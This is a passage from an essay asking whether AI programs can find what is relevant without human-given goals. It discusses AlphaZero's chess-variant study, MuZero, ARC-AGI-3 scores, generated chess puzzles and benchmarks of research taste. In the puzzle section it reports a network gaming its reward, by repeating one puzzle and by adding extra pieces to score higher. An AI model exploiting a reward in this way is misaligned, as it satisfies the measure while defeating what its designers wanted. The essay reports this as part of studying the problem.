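People did not choose their most basic goals. Evolution gave them hunger, fear and an interest in other people's approval, and their upbringing supplied much of the rest. A defender of the programs can argue that if a goal from outside can produce only borrowed significance, then human significance is borrowed as well.

*Reward is enough* (2021), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, builds a theory on a similar idea. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, must be able to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding out. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because getting food in a complicated world requires them all.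 The paper cites AlphaZero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, as a case in which training for a single goal produced knowledge of openings, tactics and endgames together.

The reward need not be sensible. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. If Silver and colleagues are right, an open-ended domain does not need to come with a suitable goal, because almost any goal would make many things relevant. But this is a hypothesis, and Go and chess are among the best evidence for it. Someone who accepts the weak conclusion will say that the inference from AlphaZero to the pebble collector is the step that needs support.

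In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton suggest that rewards for open-ended work could come from quantities that a machine can measure, such as heart rates, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. An agent helping someone get fitter could learn from their heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the person's feedback would adjust how much each of these counts. This has an advantage over asking people to rate the agent's proposals in advance, because raters would reject good ideas that they did not appreciate, as professionals might well have rejected move 37.

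The proposal weakens the premise that open-ended domains provide no goal, since people can construct a usable one from measurements. But the number of steps someone walks is not the same as their fitness, and deciding which measurements matter to a particular user is itself a problem of relevance. Silver and Sutton leave part of that problem to the user's feedback. People would still supply the significance, and they would have to do so continually, whereas the inventors of Go did so once.

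Enactivists reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection has no purposes to give to organisms. It explains why creatures with needs exist, but the needs are the creatures' own. For Jaeger and colleagues, food matters to an organism because it must keep producing and repairing its own parts or die, whatever anyone else wants from it. AlphaZero does not depend on its goal in this way. If a programmer swapped the rewards for winning (+1) and losing (−1), retraining would produce a program that is very good at losing, whereas a bacterium that avoided its food would soon die.

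This answer works well for hunger, and it restores the distinction between a creature's own ends and a program's goal. It works less well for ends that have little to do with staying alive. Salmon, for example, die after spawning. Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo mattered to him, though it did not threaten his life, and he acquired the wish to win at Go from other people. Upbringing is a harder case for this view than evolution, because an enactivist has to explain how such wishes grow out of bodily needs and become a person's own.

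The answer also doesn't settle what would follow if a machine could perish. Deleting a program whenever it lost would probably not satisfy an enactivist, because the threat would come from its operators and the program would do nothing to maintain itself. A machine that had to win games to pay for its own electricity and repairs would be a closer case. Jaeger and colleagues would still object that it does not produce its own parts, but others might accept that it had something to lose. Either way, the machine could run the same network as AlphaZero and choose the same moves.

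## Tests that change the rules, hide the goal or remove the win condition

AlphaZero had the rules of each game, an exact simulation of every move's effect, and a definite result at the end. If its ability to judge what was relevant came from these aids, programs should do much worse as researchers remove them. Several projects have changed or withheld some of the aids, but none has removed them all.

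### Chess with one rule changed

The smallest change is to a single rule, so that some of the advice people have built up over centuries no longer applies. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did this with nine chess variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They trained a separate AlphaZero network on each variant, starting from random weights and using the same settings. Players had proposed several of the variants before, some under names such as Reform Chess, but nobody had studied them closely. AlphaZero used no human games, and hardly any existed for these variants.

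The team then estimated what the pieces were worth in each variant. They took 10,000 quick games that AlphaZero had played against itself and fitted a formula that predicts the result from the pieces left on the board:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅)

Each d is the difference between the two sides' counts of one kind of piece, and each w is an adjustable weight. Tanh maps the total to a value between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives that piece's value in pawns.

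| Variant | Rule change | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | Players may never castle | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | Players may not castle in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never advance two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate wins | Leaving the opponent without a legal move wins instead of drawing | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
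| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also advance two squares from their third row | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

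The piece values for ordinary chess are close to the ones people use, so the values for the variants are probably about right too. They change little in variants where pawns move much as before. Where pawns are more mobile, every other piece is worth fewer pawns. In Pawn-sideways chess, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess.

Particular facts also gain or lose relevance. In a game of Pawn one square, Black moved a knight to a5. An experienced player would hardly consider this move in ordinary chess, because a white pawn could jump to b4 and attack two knights at once. Under the new rule, the pawn needs two turns to get there. Kramnik, a member of the team, reports that permanent pawn weaknesses do not exist in Pawn-sideways chess, so players can't use one of the main ideas for judging a position. He found some of AlphaZero's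 patterns there quite "alien".

One variant also changes the goal slightly by counting stalemate as a win. AlphaZero won 31 percent of its decisive games in this variant by stalemate, according to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the 2022 journal version of the study. That figure includes games in which it could just as well have given checkmate. Self-capture chess also shows that AlphaZero ignored things its reward left out. It occasionally captured its own queen in positions it was already winning, since its reward was no higher for winning quickly or tidily.

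The variants are therefore strong evidence that a program doesn't need human precedent, though Tomašev and colleagues had no strong human players or other programs to test these networks against. They assumed the networks were about as strong as the one for ordinary chess, and used Kramnik's opinion of the games as a check.

The study also shows only that the training method copes with new rules, because each network learned its variant from the beginning. The team didn't have the network for ordinary chess play the variants, but they did compare which openings the networks considered. They generated openings of 20 moves, ten for each side, with the no-castling network and calculated how much less probable the ordinary network made them. The average difference in the natural logarithm of the probability was 13.19, or about 0.66 per move:

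e^(−0.66) ≈ 0.52

The ordinary network thus typically gave the no-castling network's choices about half as much probability as that network did, and the Pawn one square network's choices a little over a third as much. Part of the shortfall comes from probability given to moves that the new rules forbid, which a programmer could block. The ordinary network would still have considered many of the right moves, at least in the opening, but its estimates of which moves were relevant fitted the old rules better than the new ones.

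A grandmaster can start playing as soon as someone explains the rule change. Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match without castling in December 2019, and the first no-castling tournament took place in Chennai a month later. Chess.com now offers four of the variants, including No castling and Torpedo.

In Chennai, 89 percent of the games had a winner. AlphaZero's games also suggested that chess without castling produces fewer draws. For games at one minute per move, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* puts the probability of fewer draws at 87 percent or more for each of No-castling, Torpedo, Semi-torpedo and Stalemate wins, though Stalemate wins had only 0.8 percent fewer draws. The Chennai result is weak confirmation that removing castling reduces draws, because players who are new to a format make more mistakes, which also makes draws less likely.

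AlphaZero's games show how each chess variant is likely to play out, but people decided which rules to try and whether the results were attractive. Kramnik liked chess without castling, which he had already championed in public, because both kings stay exposed. He thought forbidding castling for only the first ten moves made the game duller, since AlphaZero played slowly until it could castle.

### Learning how the game unfolds

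In every variant, the search still used an exact simulation of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed it. Their program, MuZero, has to learn what its moves lead to, and it looks ahead in three steps:

1. One part of the network turns the recent board positions, or the recent images from an Atari game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
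2. A second part takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A third part estimates from each hidden state which moves are promising and how the game will end.

MuZero's tree search repeats the second and third steps along many imagined lines of play. To train the network, the program takes a stretch of a real game, imagines the same moves from its starting position, and compares its predictions with what happened:

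loss = sum over the starting position and five further moves of (reward error + value error + move error) + c‖θ‖²

The value error measures how far the network's forecast was from the eventual result, and the move error measures how far its move probabilities were from the search's. The last term discourages extreme settings, as in AlphaGo Zero.

This formula does not penalise the network for getting the next board wrong. The hidden state only has to record what helps to predict rewards, results and good moves, which need not include where the stones are. This bears on the frame problem, in which the tea-making robot had to work out which of its stored facts a movement would change. MuZero instead learns a description of the situation that can omit facts that do not affect the reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues contrast this with earlier programs that tried to predict every pixel and so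 used most of their capacity on detail that might not matter.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network for each evaluation. It also set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. In Go, its learned model stayed reliable in searches a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. In the Atari games, its play stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations, probably because the learned model was less accurate there.

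Gary Marcus had suspected that DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had neither the rules nor a tree search, would fail at Go. MuZero succeeded with a tree search that did not use the rules, which suggests that the search was more important than the rules.

MuZero depended on some knowledge of the game rules, although Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it needs none. In a real game, the software gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position, ended the game at the right time and supplied the result. For chess, the team also lengthened the input from the last eight positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. Presumably they drew on their own knowledge of the rule that a game can be drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

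MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of practice per game for its main Atari result, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A program can practise on that scale only if it can start again after every failure and is always told its score. MuZero shows that a program doesn't have to be told what its actions will do, as long as their effects follow fixed rules and somebody supplies the reward.

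### Finding out what counts as winning

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, hides the goal as well. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player isn't told what the keys do or what completes a level, and has to find out by experiment. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

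To limit the use of human precedent, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything close to an existing video game. They also had programs play at random for up to a million steps to check that luck alone would not complete any level after the easy first one.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't imply that a typical person could finish them all.

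The score compares the number of actions that a model and a person need:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where a good human player takes 10 gets 1 percent for that level. In practice, the foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4 percent or more. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent overall because it finished very few levels, not because it finished them slowly.

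Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 have weakened what looked like good evidence that programs depend on a stated goal. In May, the leading models still scored below 1 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test in one of its two setups.

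| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The score of 70.3 percent comes from ARC Prize's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the setups differ. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own models. Neither setup reveals a game's goal.

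The adapted setup therefore makes it easier to keep relevant facts available, but it does not restore the support that ARC-AGI-3 removed. Each image has 4,096 cells, and a model that writes notes must decide which facts it will need later. Astra's notes recorded details such as the level, the lengths of a few movable parts and the order in which to change them. If Astra left out a fact that became important ten moves later, it could no longer use that fact. Such omissions may explain some of the 37-point gap between Astra's two September scores, but so may the need to repeat reasoning that the adapted setup preserves.

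On 96 percent of levels in the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. Astra worked out what mattered within a single attempt at an unfamiliar game, whereas AlphaZero and MuZero needed millions of games to learn this.

The launch version of the test still told each model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. Completing a level also leads to the next one, which confirms that the player has done the right thing. The player discovers a goal that a designer chose, so the ARC Prize Foundation is too generous when it describes this part of the task as setting goals from the player's "own intrinsic drive". The significance of each action still comes from the designer's goal, even though that goal is hidden.

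Language models can still draw on human precedent in ARC-AGI-3, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including a great deal about games. The benchmark avoids familiar games, but each game has a first level designed to teach the player and a goal that people can guess. A model that has learned how people make puzzles can use that to guess what might count as winning. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence that a program can do without a stated goal than that it can do without human examples.

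It is also unclear how much the companies' models had practised. The foundation suspects that earlier models had trained on many puzzles like those in its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' number code for colours, which its instructions had not mentioned. Most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 are private and differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but does not rule it out. Purpose-built systems can do well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on these games with 72.56 percent.

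ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Marcus agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to perform best where someone can check the answer. The results refute the view that programs can find what is relevant only after someone states the goal, but they don't show what happens when there is no goal to discover.

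### Puzzles that have to be interesting

Composing a chess puzzle comes closer to that case, because nobody wins or loses by it. A good puzzle has to surprise and please the solver. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a network on puzzles from Lichess, which come from games people play online, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. This required a reward, so they had to turn part of what makes a puzzle good into numbers.

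The reward depends on two conditions. The solution must be unique, meaning that the best move must be clearly better than the second best. On a scale from −1 to 1, its value has to be at least 0.5 higher, which equals 25 points out of 100 in the expected score. The move must also be counter-intuitive, meaning that a chess engine finds it only after looking fairly far ahead. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a later study that uses the same measure, writes it as:

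counter-intuitiveness = 0.8 × d / 50 − 0.1 × v / 9

Here d is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the move, and v is the value of any piece the move captures. A puzzle passes if the result is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find it. For a move that captures a queen, the minimum depth is 13, since people look at such captures first.

The network received a reward of 1 for a position that met both conditions, 0 for any other legal position, and -2 for an illegal one. With only this reward, the network soon found one successful puzzle and produced it over and over. Feng and colleagues had to add filters that rejected puzzles too similar to earlier ones. The network also learned to raise its reward by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight, so the team gave such positions no reward.

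KataGo's lost rings of stones already counted as failures under its reward for winning. The puzzle network's repeated puzzle counted as a success under its reward, so people had to notice that it was not what they wanted. The puzzle had a unique solution and was counter-intuitive every time. Repeating it was worthless only because a reader would already have seen it, which the original reward did not measure.

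After these corrections, 2.5 percent of the network's positions passed the test for counter-intuitive puzzles, compared with 0.22 percent before reinforcement learning and 2.1 percent of the Lichess puzzles. Feng and colleagues then used other programs to look for themes that players find beautiful, and selected the best results for a booklet. In one of its puzzles, White moves a rook with check and leaves both rooks undefended. After Black takes one, White moves the queen to a corner and lets Black take the other, since the queen and a bishop are enough to win.

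Chess experts rated the generated puzzles more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than puzzles from books, and almost as good as classic compositions. Three well-known experts who reviewed the booklet also acknowledged its creativity. This is good evidence that a network can produce things people find interesting when it is directly rewarded only for a rough proxy for interest.

However, the standard for creativity was human throughout. Feng and colleagues took their criteria from chess literature and weighted them using positions that people had picked out as counter-intuitive. A further penalty kept the network close to the Lichess puzzles so that its positions would look realistic. People also chose the puzzles for the booklet and judged it. The rules about winning still applied, because they determine which move solves a puzzle. The network satisfied an existing taste without changing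 it, so in Kelly's terms it was imitating Bach rather than doing what Schoenberg did.

### Proofs of problems that people chose

Unlike puzzle composition, mathematical research has a fixed check. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes with a version that the computer program Lean can verify line by line. Such a check doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so a proof that every expert found ugly or pointless would still pass, just as the rules of Go allowed move 37.

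Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but people rely on experts such as Dana Moshkovitz to judge whether it contains anything important. Her comment that the construction is completely new is evidence that the system found something relevant to the problem that specialists had missed, much as professionals' reactions to move 37 were. Her comment is better evidence in one respect, because the construction is known to work.

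Mathematicians had already established that the conjecture was worth proving, so the system did not have to discover this. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems no efficient program can improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods, unless P equals NP. Its many consequences made it an obvious target. The same is true of the other famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026, which became famous because people cared about them.

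The Fields medallists who distinguished solving problems from understanding them also argued, in their September 2026 declaration, that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians who work on a hard problem often hope to learn why it is hard and which related questions to ask next, but training a system to produce valid proofs doesn't reward it for learning either.

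This objection is about what people should want from mathematics, and it doesn't make the proofs less impressive as answers to the problems. But it does show that the proofs leave the system's sense of importance in mathematics untested. To demonstrate that sense, a system would have to pose a question that nobody had asked and that turned out to be worth answering. A proof checker can't be used to grade this test, because an unimportant question can have a valid answer.

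### Judging which research matters

Tests of research judgement in AI itself are meant to measure some of what a proof checker does not. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the tests use different standards.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. Each of its eight tasks sets the problem in advance, and the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent writes the code for every model, so the models' own programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computation for its experiments counts as having twice the taste.

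On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts. In TasteVal, as in a game of Go, the experts competed with the model rather than judging it, so a model could beat them with an experiment they would have thought pointless. The result shows that a model can tell which experiments are relevant to a problem in a field where nobody can list all the possible experiments beforehand. However, most tasks had only two or three experts, so the best human attempt may be well short of what people can do.

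*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a skill closer to choosing a problem. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research, both written by an earlier model, and picks the better one. No experiment can settle which proposal is better, so the one experienced researchers preferred counts as correct.

Even the researchers agreed only about 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues had them talk in pairs, then kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with the judgements on the remaining 92 pairs of proposals 77 percent of the time.

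The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of pairs, and most others scored close to chance. Because the test used few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 that same month, scored below chance.

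Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs belong to the full set of 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question. A proposal can be highly relevant to a question and still not be worth a year's work. The models may have judged relevance reasonably well but missed what made one project matter more than another, though 18 pairs are too few to establish this.

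Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect measure of judgement. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less well than a network trained on human games, but it was the stronger player. A model with a better sense of importance than the researchers would lose marks in TASTE whenever it was right and they were wrong. In Go, game results showed which disagreements were insights. TASTE has no equivalent, so a score near chance could mean either poor judgement or different judgement. Poor judgement is more likely, because the team selected pairs for clarity, and a model with good judgement should at least agree with experts on clear cases.

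Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, and compared these with the work those fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as the human research communities did, but were far worse at anticipating the particular approaches.

This standard avoids asking a few people for quick opinions, but it still depends on what people choose to adopt. A proposal that nobody took up counts as a failure even if it would have worked, and one that followed a fashion counts as a success. By this standard, a program that recommended the early 3-3 invasion in 2015 would have scored badly, because professionals did not start playing it until 2017.

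A fairer test would let models and researchers each choose problems, give both sets the same resources, and compare the results several years later. Later work would expose some of the experts' mistakes as well as the models'. People would still have to decide which outcomes were valuable, but they would be judging results instead of the promise of proposals.
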